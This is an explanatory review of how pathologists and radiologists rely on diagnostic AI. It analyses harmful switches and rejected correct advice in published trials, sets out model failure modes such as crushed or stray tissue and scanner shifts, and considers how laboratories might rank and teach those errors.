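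The paper's abstract reports higher accuracy with AI for both high-grade dysplasia and carcinoma. For high-grade dysplasia, however, the significant difference is between the aided pathologists and the model alone. The pathologists' own accuracy rose only from 78.8% unaided to 80.3% with AI, which could be chance. The gains were larger for carcinoma, where accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.7% and the share of carcinomas that the pathologists recognised rose from 82.7% to 88.8%. These gains are less certain than they look, because Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues used one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would have put both p-values above the usual 0.05 limit.

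The published figures imply that, across all four categories, the pathologists classified about 64% of slides correctly without AI and 69% with it, while the model alone also classified 64% correctly. The pathologists and the model together outperformed either one alone, which meets the strict test of appropriate reliance that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. This was possible because the pathologists and the model often erred on different slides.

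The model's dangerous errors were the six carcinomas, out of 39 in the test set, that it placed in a milder category. Eight pathologists read each of the six with the AI's advice, so there were 48 readings in which the advice could lead them to miss a cancer. They recognised the carcinoma in 29 readings and missed it in 19. In five of those 19, the same pathologist had made the correct diagnosis without AI, so these five are the harmful switches. In the other 14, the pathologist missed the carcinoma both with and without the AI.

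Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues do not report how many of the 29 successful readings were also correct without AI, so the exact rate of harmful switches is unknown. If all 29 were, there were 34 chances for a harmful switch and the rate was 15%; otherwise it was higher.

All six carcinomas had low confidence scores, and all six slides had visible peculiarities. Four had tissue cut at a slant, one had crushed tissue, and one had carcinoma beneath a normal surface. A newly qualified pathologist and a community pathologist with no head-and-neck specialisation nevertheless accepted the model's diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. Two head-and-neck specialists also missed carcinomas they had recognised without the AI, but both diagnosed high-grade dysplasia, a less harmful mistake. One had accepted the model's diagnosis, and the other had rejected its suggestion of low-grade dysplasia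 but had not raised the diagnosis as far as carcinoma.

All the pathologists had received a tutorial by video call and a written user guide, which Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude were insufficient for less experienced readers. That conclusion is fair, but it rests on two people and a handful of slides. The experiment had no group without the tutorial, so it can't show how many missed carcinomas the tutorial prevented. The paper also doesn't describe what the tutorial taught about low scores, and a tutorial can explain how to use a platform without teaching people which slides its model gets wrong.

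The confidence scores did contain useful information. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues measured agreement with the reference diagnosis using kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.73 without AI to 0.81 with it on slides with high scores, but only from 0.52 to 0.53 on slides with low scores, where the AI brought no clear benefit.

However, the model was sometimes wrong even when its confidence score was high. According to the paper's text, it classified three high-grade dysplasias as carcinoma, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three. The results table implies six such errors, so it is unclear whether the pathologists corrected them all.

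### Fifteen wrong predictions in a lung trial

The largest experiment tested PulmoFoundation, a model specialised in lung tissue. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, recruited eight pathologists at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, four with more than five years of experience in chest pathology and four with less. Each read 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart, and half of them started with the AI. They had four tasks:

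- deciding whether a tumour in a biopsy began in the lung or spread there from elsewhere
- separating benign from malignant tissue in frozen sections, which laboratories prepare while the patient is still in surgery
- distinguishing the two main types of lung cancer
- identifying the organ in which a tumour began

In the AI round, the pathologists saw the slides and the model's predicted diagnosis, but no confidence score. Their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, all eight improved, and the median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds. Guo, Zhang and colleagues report enough detail in their supplementary tables to reconstruct every combination of answers:

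| Pathologist alone | AI | Pathologist with AI | Readings | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 4,327 | Agreement on the right answer |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 20 | Right answer lost despite right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 473 | Helpful switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 324 | Right advice rejected |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 22 | Wrong advice rejected |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Harmful switch |
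| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 4 | Corrected despite wrong advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | Shared error |

The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 aided readings, which came from 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists. In 93 of the 120 (77.5%), the final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. This rate overstates over-reliance, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The other 12 were harmful switches, in which the pathologist had been right without AI and changed to the wrong diagnosis.

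Those 12 harmful switches make up 0.2% of all the aided readings and 10% of the readings with a wrong prediction. A harmful switch was possible only in the 34 readings where the pathologist had been right without the AI and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those readings was 35%. If the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 20% to 54%, but the true uncertainty is greater because the readings come from so few cases. Even so, pathologists who had been right without the AI had a substantial chance of ending up wrong when its prediction was wrong.

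Working alone, the pathologists were right in only 28% of the readings where the AI erred, compared with 85% of those where it was right. Thirteen of the 15 cases were among the third that the pathologists found hardest without AI. The earlier arithmetic for disagreements assumed that the AI's errors were independent of the pathologists', which was far from true here. A pathologist who recognised such a case and ignored the AI would still usually have been wrong, so she would have needed another stain or a specialist's opinion.

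The word "switch" can be misleading here. Half of the pathologists read with AI first, so their wrong aided diagnosis came weeks before their correct unaided one. The random reading order in Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues' study creates the same problem. Some switches would also have happened without AI. Pathologists went wrong despite correct advice in 20 readings, which shows some ordinary inconsistency. Those were only 0.5% of the readings in which pathologist and AI were both right at the outset, but the rate is probably much higher on difficult cases. Neither experiment had a control group that read twice without AI, so it is unknown how many of the 12 switches the AI caused.

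After the trial, Guo, Zhang and colleagues divided the cases into three groups by the model's confidence. All 15 errors fell in the lowest group, which fits the result in the larynx. But that group contained 242 cases, and the AI was right in 94% of them, while the pathologists alone were right in 77%. If the pathologists had seen the scores and overruled the AI whenever its confidence was low, they would have made more mistakes. They could use a low score to choose which cases to examine more closely, but not to decide whether to prefer their own answer to the AI's.

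### Rejecting the right answer

In the lung trial, the AI's prediction was right in 797 readings where the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was wrong. The pathologists corrected their diagnosis in 473 of these and stayed wrong in 324, or 41%. Those 324 readings made up about three-quarters of all the errors that remained with AI, and they outnumbered the harmful switches by 27 to one. If the pathologists had copied every prediction, their accuracy would have been 97.7% instead of 91.7%.

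The pathologists showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. They corrected 59% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, but gave up only 35% of their right answers when it was wrong. If they had switched equally often but at random, they would have given up about 20 right answers instead of 12. Their main fault was following the AI too rarely, since it was right in 96% of the disagreements in which one side was right.

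This does not justify copying the AI everywhere, because the cases came from the hospital where Guo, Zhang and colleagues developed the model. The model performed markedly worse at two other hospitals on a related task, telling lung tumours from metastases in surgical specimens. The pathologists also knew nothing about the model's development or training data, so they had little basis for deferring to it when they disagreed.

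On these figures, a course on AI errors could easily backfire. Even if it prevented all 12 harmful switches, the benefit would vanish if it also made the pathologists slightly more suspicious in general and they rejected 12 of the 473 corrections they had accepted, or about one in 39. A course for such a model has to teach narrow, recognisable failure modes, and it should probably also teach where the model is reliable.

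The larynx experiment shows a similar imbalance for carcinoma, its most serious category. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues describe 15 readings in which the model correctly identified a carcinoma but the pathologist called it high-grade dysplasia, in addition to 19 carcinomas that both missed. These figures add up to 34, one short of the paper's total of 35 missed carcinomas. Twelve of those 15 correct predictions had high confidence scores. The pathologists missed three times as many carcinomas by rejecting correct advice as by making harmful switches. Most of their other rejections were over the boundary between normal tissue and low-grade dysplasia, where errors matter less.

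How often the model was right explains much of this. The eight pathologists rejected its answer in about 6% of the 264 readings where it recognised a carcinoma. Where it missed the carcinoma, they missed it too in 40% of readings, but there were only 48 such readings. Overall the AI helped, since the published detection rates imply that missed carcinomas fell from about 54 readings to 35.

In the tumour-cell experiment, participants under-relied on the AI by adjusting their estimates too little. When the AI's figure was closer to the truth, they still gave about a quarter of the weight to their own estimate. This is a mild fault, since they couldn't know which figure was better.

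### Why radiologists seem easier to mislead

Results from radiology are far more alarming. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists classified breast images with suggestions from a simulated AI. The investigators deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% and 46% correctly.

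Much of the contrast between the fall of 60 percentage points in mammography and PulmoFoundation's 0.2% comes from the denominators. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the mammography set and 2.3% of the lung readings. A fairer comparison is the share of correct answers that readers lost when they met a wrong suggestion. If the radiologists would have been right about 80% of the time without any suggestion, the inexperienced ones lost about three-quarters of their correct answers and the most experienced ones a little under half. The corresponding figure in the lung trial was 35%. The 80% assumption probably exaggerates the harm in mammography, because correct suggestions will have raised that figure.

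The source of the errors also matters. PulmoFoundation made its mistakes mostly on cases that pathologists also got wrong, so there were few correct answers it could lead them to change. Investigators who invent errors can put them on cases that readers would normally get right. The tasks also differ, because readers sort mammograms into graded categories of suspicion, and a suggestion can more easily move a reader between two neighbouring categories than between two distinct types of cancer.

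Reading order may also affect how much AI errors lower accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and radiography students looked for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. They gave their own answer first, then saw a heatmap, and then the AI's diagnosis with a percentage for its confidence. The AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations, a higher share than in the mammography experiment. Yet its wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points, from 62.3% to 57.5%, while its right answers raised accuracy from 49.2% to 62.6%.

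A high rate of wrong advice therefore does not always produce a large fall in accuracy. Committing to an answer first may have protected the participants, or made them stubborn. They may also have noticed how poor the AI was, since their average trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The experiment is also a weak test because each participant received only three examinations and 43% viewed them on a phone. Neither radiology experiment varied only the error rate or only the reading order, so these explanations are inferences from the designs.

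### Experience

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike, but several of these results suggest that experience offers some protection. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides one of the clearest examples. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the arteries, on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI but only seven with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group supplied only 30 such readings, but the pattern matches the mammography results, in which experience reduced the harm from AI errors but did not eliminate it.

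In the tumour-cell experiment, Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, from under five years to over 15. The normalised weight of advice, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each higher band, an expected difference of 0.18 between the lowest and highest bands. But only two participants were in the lowest band, compared with 15 in the highest.

Lower reliance on AI does not necessarily mean better judgement, because this analysis pools good and bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced pathologists may also make too little use of accurate predictions. In the lung trial, less experienced pathologists' accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points with AI, from about 76% to 88%, while more experienced pathologists' accuracy rose by 4.4 points, from about 91% to 95%. Both groups remained less accurate than the model. Guo, Zhang and colleagues do not break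 down the 12 harmful switches by experience, so the trial cannot show which group resisted wrong predictions better. A course that taught junior pathologists only to be sceptical could reduce their larger gain from AI.

Feeling confident after seeing the AI's answer is a poor reason for a pathologist to skip a check. Participants in the tumour-cell experiment relied less on the AI when they had been confident in their unaided estimate, and more when they were confident in their aided one. The second finding does not show that confidence causes reliance, because seeing an AI estimate similar to their own may produce both. Average confidence rose with AI from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 in this experiment, and from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 in the lung trial.

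### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues counted 19 harmful switches in 280 readings with the ten-second countdown and 19 in 280 without it. The average error in the switched readings was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points from the reference compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias, but the individual errors varied so much that a gap of this size between two groups of 19 readings could easily be due to chance.

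The evidence that people rely on the AI more when short of time is firmer, because it draws on nearly all the readings. The average normalised weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In the regression, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* also reports that the countdown weakened participants' tendency to favour advice that matched their own mistaken first estimate. Participants in a hurry seem to have used the AI's figure more, whether or not it agreed with theirs.

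A timer on a single image only roughly imitates a busy day in the laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting. In the lung trial, the pathologists had no time limit per case and two weeks to finish each round. A department that tests its staff under similarly relaxed conditions may underestimate how much they rely on the AI when the caseload is heavy.

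## Finding the errors worth teaching

In the larynx experiment, all six carcinomas that the model missed were on slides with visible peculiarities. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues do not report how many other slides with the same peculiarities the model classified correctly, so the experiment does not show whether pathologists should be taught to treat them as warning signs. To find failure modes, a laboratory has to count the model's successes as well as its errors. It also has to decide which peculiarities to count, and knowing why models go wrong helps with that decision.

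### Damaged, marked and stray tissue

The lining of the larynx is made of layers of cells, and pathologists judge dysplasia partly by how far up through the layers the abnormal cells reach. A cut at right angles to the surface shows the layers in order. A slanted cut runs along the deep layers, where cells are naturally dark and crowded, so normal tissue can look precancerous and the edge of an invasive tumour can be hard to make out. Slanted cuts mislead pathologists too. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues show two slides with slanted cuts on which pathologists mistook normal lining for low-grade dysplasia while the model was right. A rule to override the model on every slanted cut would have replaced its correct reading of those slides with the pathologists' wrong one.

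When tissue is crushed, its nuclei smear into dark streaks and its glands lose their outlines. A fold doubles the tissue's thickness, making it darker and partly out of focus. *GrandQC* (2024), a paper on checking slide quality, reports that virtually all scanned slides contain some such defect and that every type can make a model miss a tumour or flag one that isn't there. Models often give no warning when this happens, because most have to choose from a fixed set of diagnoses that does not include "uncertain".

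Damage may still explain fewer errors than one would expect. Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, reviewed 218 slides that the program IGUANA had wrongly classified as normal. IGUANA sorts bowel biopsies into normal and abnormal, and its developers intend it to report the normal ones without a pathologist. The reviewers rated only six of the slides as poor quality.

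Pathologists have long used ink to mark suspicious areas on glass slides, and *SliDL* (2023), a paper on software for preparing slide images, warns that a model may learn to recognise the ink instead of the cancer. Bubbles and dust fall at random, but ink usually lies near tissue that matters, as *Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images* (2024) points out. However, *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence* (2022) considers ink unlikely to be a problem on slides scanned routinely. Ink is therefore mainly a worry when a laboratory tests a model on archived slides, and it probably doesn't deserve much time in a course.

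Stray tissue is a better subject to teach, because pathologists already know how to spot it. Fragments from another patient can reach a slide on a dirty instrument or in the water bath where technicians float the slices. In *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023) trained a prostate cancer detector that was 92% accurate, then digitally added pieces of other tissue to the biopsies. Adding a few patches from a bladder tumour, covering 0.033 square millimetres, raised the false positive rate to 97%.

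Like many slide-level models, the detector divides the image into small squares, gives each a weight called attention, and bases its answer on the weighted average. It was trained only on prostate biopsies, so it had not been taught to ignore bladder tissue. In all four models that Irmakci and colleagues tested, foreign squares received at least as much attention as the average square of the patient's own tissue. The 97% is a worst case, because the investigators chose patches that received high attention. They cite earlier findings of stray tissue on up to 3% of slides, with 0.4% of the fragments posing a high risk of misdiagnosis. A laboratory that produces a million slides a year would have up to about 120 high-risk slides. That estimate presumably concerns human readers, so the number that could cause a model to err may be higher.

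### Stains, scanners and hospitals

Laboratories use slightly different staining recipes and scanners, so the same tumour can look pinker, paler or sharper from one hospital to the next. These differences had a large effect on older models. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, tested models that find dividing cells in breast cancer. The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct. The average F1 score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when they came from different ones.

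Many newer systems build on a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features of tissue from a huge collection of images. Developers then add a small component for the specific task. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found that twelve such models were more robust than older networks, but size did not reliably help, and all did worse when the test images were unlike the training images.

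Foundation models also detect which hospital a slide came from. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, tested 20 of them on tissue from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in every one. The features the models extract reveal the hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy, according to *BIFOLD and Aignostics researchers introduce PathoROB* (2026), an account by one of the institutes involved. This can cause errors when diagnosis correlates with hospital in the training data. If most slides from one hospital are benign, for example, a system can treat that hospital's colours as a sign that tissue is benign. In one of the institute's examples, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal for this reason.

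Developers are making models less sensitive to differences between hospitals. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), extra training raised every tested model's score on an index of how much more strongly its features reflect biology than the hospital a slide came from. The gains ranged from 0.05 to 0.37, and the scores converged on about 0.9. The 20 models in the earlier comparison had scored between 0.46 and 0.88, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

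The more immediate problem for a pathologist is that the confidence score can change with the scanner. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 384 breast cancer slides, each scanned on five scanners. The models ranked the slides from least to most suspicious about equally well on every scanner, but the probabilities shifted. A slide that scores 0.55 on one scanner might score 0.45 on another, and a system with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would flag only the first scan. Two scanners of the same make and model gave nearly identical results.

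The final diagnosis may change less than this suggests. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), three models graded the same slides from three scanners. Most slides received the same grade each time, and most of the rest moved by one grade group, such as from 2 to 3.

It is hard to teach pathologists to look for scanner effects, because a department usually has one or two scanners and its pathologists never see the contrast. It is better to check the threshold on the department's own scans before anyone uses the model. Pathologists can, however, see when a slide is exceptionally pale. In *Detection of malignancy in whole slide images of endometrial cancer biopsies* (2023), a preliminary filter wrongly classified very pale tissue as blood or mucus and discarded it, so the diagnostic network never analysed it. Faults in this preparatory stage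 probably explained five of the 15 malignant slides that the system got wrong.

### Rare, small and borderline lesions

A model that does well on a disease overall can still do badly on an unusual form of it. IGUANA missed 11 polyps of a variety rich in mucus-producing goblet cells. It recognises the common kind of polyp by the saw-toothed outline of its glands, which this variety largely lacks. It also missed an adenocarcinoma made up mostly of signet ring cells, in which a drop of mucus pushes the nucleus to one side. The carcinoma beneath normal lining in the larynx is probably another example, since a model trained on few such cases has had little chance to learn that a normal surface doesn't rule out cancer.

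IGUANA can make errors on small lesions even when they are typical. The most common difficulty that Evans and colleagues noted was abnormal tissue confined to a small part of the slide. In one case, IGUANA marked the abnormal glands correctly, but the rest of the slide was normal and the program classified the whole slide as normal. In another, the abnormal fragment was so small that the program left it out of its analysis. A pathologist who looks at the overlay as well as the classification could catch the first error but not the second.

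Borderline cases are common, but many are hardly errors. On review, Evans and colleagues judged ten of the 218 "missed" slides to be normal or insignificantly abnormal. When specialists disagree about whether a tumour is grade group 2 or 3, the reference diagnosis depends partly on who sat on the panel. A course can teach pathologists that the model's grade is uncertain in such cases, but not that their own is better.

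Sometimes the image doesn't contain enough information for a diagnosis. For 16 of IGUANA's misses, the reviewers suspected a polyp but would have asked for deeper slices of the tissue before deciding. Unlike IGUANA, a pathologist can request those slices, order another stain or read what the endoscopist saw. A tool is also limited by its list of possible answers. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) published a teaching case in 2019 about an imaginary program that sorts cervical biopsies into six categories, from normal to invasive carcinoma. It labels a herpes infection "benign reactive", which is the correct choice among its six categories, but a pathologist who takes that label for a complete diagnosis will miss the infection. A missing category is one of the easiest failure modes to teach, because the laboratory can identify it from the product's specification without testing.

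### From errors to a ranked list

A laboratory or developer can find out which of these kinds of case a particular model tends to get wrong by assembling a large set of past cases and labelling each by diagnosis, subtype and visible peculiarities. The labellers should not know which cases the model got wrong, because anyone who studies only the errors will find something odd about most of them. The six larynx slides are weak evidence for this reason. Labelling is slow, and even Google has had difficulty obtaining subtype labels.

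The next step is to check that the errors are real. Evans and colleagues began with 230 missed slides and removed ten that were outside IGUANA's scope or were actually normal. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* (Evans and Snead, 2024) describes an earlier review in which several of the model's most confident "false alarms" turned out to be mistakes in the reference labels.

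The laboratory then calculates an error rate for each kind of case, both for the model and for pathologists working without it. The IGUANA review lists how many slides of each disease the program missed, such as 11 of collagenous colitis, but not how many it got right, and it does not compare the program with unaided pathologists. It also leaves out the 116 normal slides that IGUANA classified as abnormal. That omission is sensible for a program meant to clear normal biopsies, but not for one that advises a pathologist on every slide.

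Evans and Snead argue that counting errors is not enough without assessing their effect on patients. Model training usually penalises all mistakes equally, but a missed bowel cancer and a missed patch of mild inflammation have very different consequences. In the IGUANA review, clinicians rated the harm each miss would have caused on a five-level scale from the Royal College of Pathologists, which runs from no impact to severe injury or death. Of the 129 patients whose full set of biopsies they could assess, 114 (88.4%) would have come to no harm from the misses, mostly because another biopsy showed the disease or because the missed polyp was low-risk and already removed. One patient would have suffered major harm. When the reviewers treated each slide as the only one the patient had, the share of misses that would have caused some harm rose to 57.1%. Reviewers therefore have to consider all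 of a patient's biopsies when judging harm, especially in prostate cancer, where there may be a dozen other cores.

In an invented example of the ranking, a department reads 10,000 prostate slides a year, and its pathologists and urologists have agreed on a harm weight for each kind of error.

| Kind of slide | Slides a year | Model's errors | Unaided pathologists' errors | Harm weight | Model's errors × harm | Avoidable errors × harm |
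|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline grade | 800 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Crushed tissue | 300 | 60 | 30 | 3 | 180 | 90 |
| Rare cancer variant | 20 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| Stray tissue | 100 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 | 36 |

Ranking errors by frequency times harm puts borderline grades first. But the pathologists err there as often as the model, so they would gain nothing by preferring their own answer. The last column counts only the errors they would avoid by relying on their own answer instead of the model's, and it puts crushed tissue first. The rare variant comes a close second, even though it appears on only 20 slides a year. The weights are a matter of judgement. The five levels of the harm scale can't be used as weights, because level 5 is far more than five times as bad as level 1. Evans and Snead cite a review of research on pathologists' own errors that found 81 different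 definitions of a major discrepancy, so a department shouldn't expect to find agreed weights in the literature.

A laboratory that compares dozens of subtypes will also find some whose error rates are high only by chance. It should confirm the few with the highest rates on new cases before teaching them. The list applies to only one version of the model, since a new version may introduce different errors.

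### What sixty cases can show

A department might hope to get its list from the test it has to run anyway before using a new model. Suppose it tries the model on 60 of its own cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^60. The one-sided 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

If a model reads 60 randomly chosen slides without error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, the upper 95% confidence limit. If six of those slides show crushed tissue, the same calculation for those six gives 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.393, so the error rate on crushed tissue could be as high as about 39%. A model that errs on one crushed slide in five would still have a 26% chance of reading all six correctly. If a rare variant appears on one slide in 500, there is only an 11% chance that 60 randomly chosen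 slides will include it.

CAP set the figure of 60 for validating slide scanning systems, not for this purpose. Its 2013 guideline asks for at least 60 cases for each application. CAP's teaching case applies the guideline's principles to AI but says that no specific number exists for AI and that the laboratory's medical director must choose one. Albert reports that in December 2025 CAP was still working on a guide to AI.

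Careful slide selection helps to a limited extent. For its test of 318 slides, the Galveston department deliberately included variant cancers, very small cancers and benign tissue that mimics cancer. Albert does not say how many of the 104 malignant slides were variants. If there were ten, the true miss rate for variants could still be 26%, even though none of them was missed.

To bring the upper bound on the error rate for a single failure mode below 5%, a department would need 59 cases of that kind without an error. It could find 59 crushed biopsies in its archive, but it is unlikely to find 59 examples of every rare variant. The department therefore can't compile the list of errors to teach from local validation alone. The candidates have to come from the developer's much larger test sets, published error reviews or cases pooled by several hospitals. The department can then use its own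 cases to check the few errors that matter most with its own stains and scanner.

### Patterns that people can learn

Once a failure mode is on the list, someone has to describe it in terms of what the pathologist can see. "Low performance on out-of-distribution morphology" doesn't tell a pathologist what to look for. "The model misses cancer in glands squeezed into dark streaks, so if it hasn't flagged them, zoom in and consider an extra stain" gives the cue, the direction of the error and a response. Some cues come from knowing what the model confuses. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors* (2026), a review that covers software for finding cancer along nerves, notes that such programs mistake smooth muscle and bundles of connective tissue for nerves. Pathologists can learn to check for both when the software reports a nerve.

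Bansal and colleagues tested which error patterns people can work out for themselves. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 25 for each version of a game. Objects of different colours, shapes and sizes moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin classified each as defective or not. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button to get the correct answer and earn nothing. Workers saw the outcome after every round. They could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

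Workers scored higher when Marvin erred on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it erred on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also tended to fall when the objects had more features. For one worker, Marvin failed on all small circles. The worker learned to distrust the small red ones, then the small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter.

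Workers also learned the pattern more easily when Marvin's errors were consistent. In some versions Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and never on the others. The share of workers who made the best choice then rose towards 100% over the game, although the 70% pattern was harder to learn. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the rest, the share stayed close to 50%. The payoffs may partly explain this. Even a worker who followed the pattern perfectly would have lost 16 cents on about one in seven of the objects outside it, which must have made it harder to see that the strategy was good.

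The workers were not experts. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it is. Pathologists have a harder task because they seldom find out promptly whether the AI was right, and because real failure modes are much less regular than Marvin's. In the invented department, the model errs on only 20% of crushed slides. A pathologist who reads ten of them will see about eight correct answers and may well conclude that the model handles crushed tissue well. A course can at least state the pattern, which nobody did for the workers. The experiment still supports using short cues with one or two visible features, and leaving out any failure mode that takes a paragraph of exceptions to describe.

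Some errors have no cue. IGUANA missed several slides of acute and chronic inflammation with features it should have been able to detect, and Evans and colleagues could not explain why. Worse, according to the review of perineural invasion, a program can miss the disease with high confidence and so give the pathologist no reason to look again. Teaching pathologists that a program "sometimes misses inflammation" would be the kind of general warning that leads them to reject right answers. The pathologist's best protection against these errors is to examine the whole slide and reach a diagnosis before looking at the AI's.

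## Whether telling clinicians about AI errors changes their decisions

Once a department has a short list of failure modes, the easiest way to use it is to share it with pathologists in a fact sheet, slides or an hour's lecture. As of late 2026, no published trial seems to have randomly assigned pathologists to either learn a model's failure modes or not, and then compared how the two groups handled wrong advice. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with other clinicians either.

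Researchers still recommend training. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections with a fictitious AI that was right 86% of the time. Students and the least experienced physicians followed its wrong advice most often, which the researchers took as support for better education and recurring training. They may be right, but the participants received no training and knew nothing about the AI before they used it.

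Several experiments have tested other kinds of information, from a single accuracy figure to a warning light on each case. The results look better when the information is more specific to the case being read, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that specificity is the reason.

### An accuracy rate and a description of the algorithm

Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, asked 116 pathologists and students to grade 12 prostate biopsies online. They graded four without advice, four with an AI-recommended grade, and four with a recommended grade plus the algorithm's accuracy rate and an explanation of how it reaches decisions. Their accuracy was 87% without advice and 92% with it. The extra information made no significant difference.

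The experiment could not have shown whether pathologists got better at catching AI errors, because the algorithm was a mock-up that always recommended the correct grade, according to CAP Today's *Use of artificial intelligence in clinical diagnosis* (2022). Participants had no wrong advice to reject, so the best strategy was to accept everything. A fact sheet that made them better at spotting AI errors would have left their accuracy unchanged, and one that made them suspicious would have lowered it. The result is therefore not good evidence that explaining an AI to pathologists doesn't help. The information was also poorly suited to catching errors, because a pathologist can learn from an accuracy rate how often the AI errs but not on which slides.

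The experiment is a fairer test of whether an accuracy figure persuades people to follow a good AI more often. Participants still gave the wrong grade in 8% of their answers when the AI showed them the right one, so there was room for improvement. Judging by the averages, correct advice removed only about five of every 13 errors, and showing the accuracy figure did not noticeably reduce the rest. But each condition produced at most 464 answers (116 people and four slides). Even if every answer were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 3.5 percentage points, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

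The paper also gives an odds ratio of 13.30 for the effect of AI advice, although the rise from 87% to 92% alone gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. The larger figure, which does not mean that pathologists became 13 times better, presumably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between images, like the one in the preprint, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence, With and Without Information, on Pathologists' Decisions*.

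Meyer and colleagues conclude that pathologists are willing to rely on AI regardless of its accuracy or explanations. Their study can't support the claim about accuracy, because the advice was equally accurate throughout. They also recruited participants through an open Facebook group and did not check their credentials. A more useful result for course design is that participants' reliance on the AI was related to their general beliefs about AI's usefulness, but not to their opinion of the particular tool. If people bring a general attitude to every AI tool they use, a course could try to change that attitude.

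### Warnings about AI in general

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested this with 92 radiologists, who read the same 15 mammograms and placed each breast in a BI-RADS category, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. They could click a button to see an AI's suggestion. The investigators had made up the suggestions but told participants that the AI was real. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories.

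In one part of the experiment, some radiologists watched a video before they began. One video covered the pitfalls and limitations of medical AI, another its promise, and a third both. A fourth group saw no video. In the other part, radiologists saw no video but received different amounts of explanation with each AI suggestion. Across the whole experiment, radiologists were right in 78% of decisions when the suggestion was right and in 28% when it was wrong. Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between the four groups in the video part, or between the groups given more and less explanation.

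The gap between 78% and 28% may exaggerate the harm that wrong suggestions did, because the experiment had no control group without AI and some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder. The lack of any visible benefit from the warning video still matters. A radiologist who has just heard experts describe the pitfalls of AI knows that some suggestions may be wrong but has no better idea which ones, like the pathologist in the earlier example who became more suspicious of every answer. A better video could hardly have helped, because the investigators spread the errors evenly between left and right breasts and between overdiagnosis and underdiagnosis, so there was no failure mode to describe.

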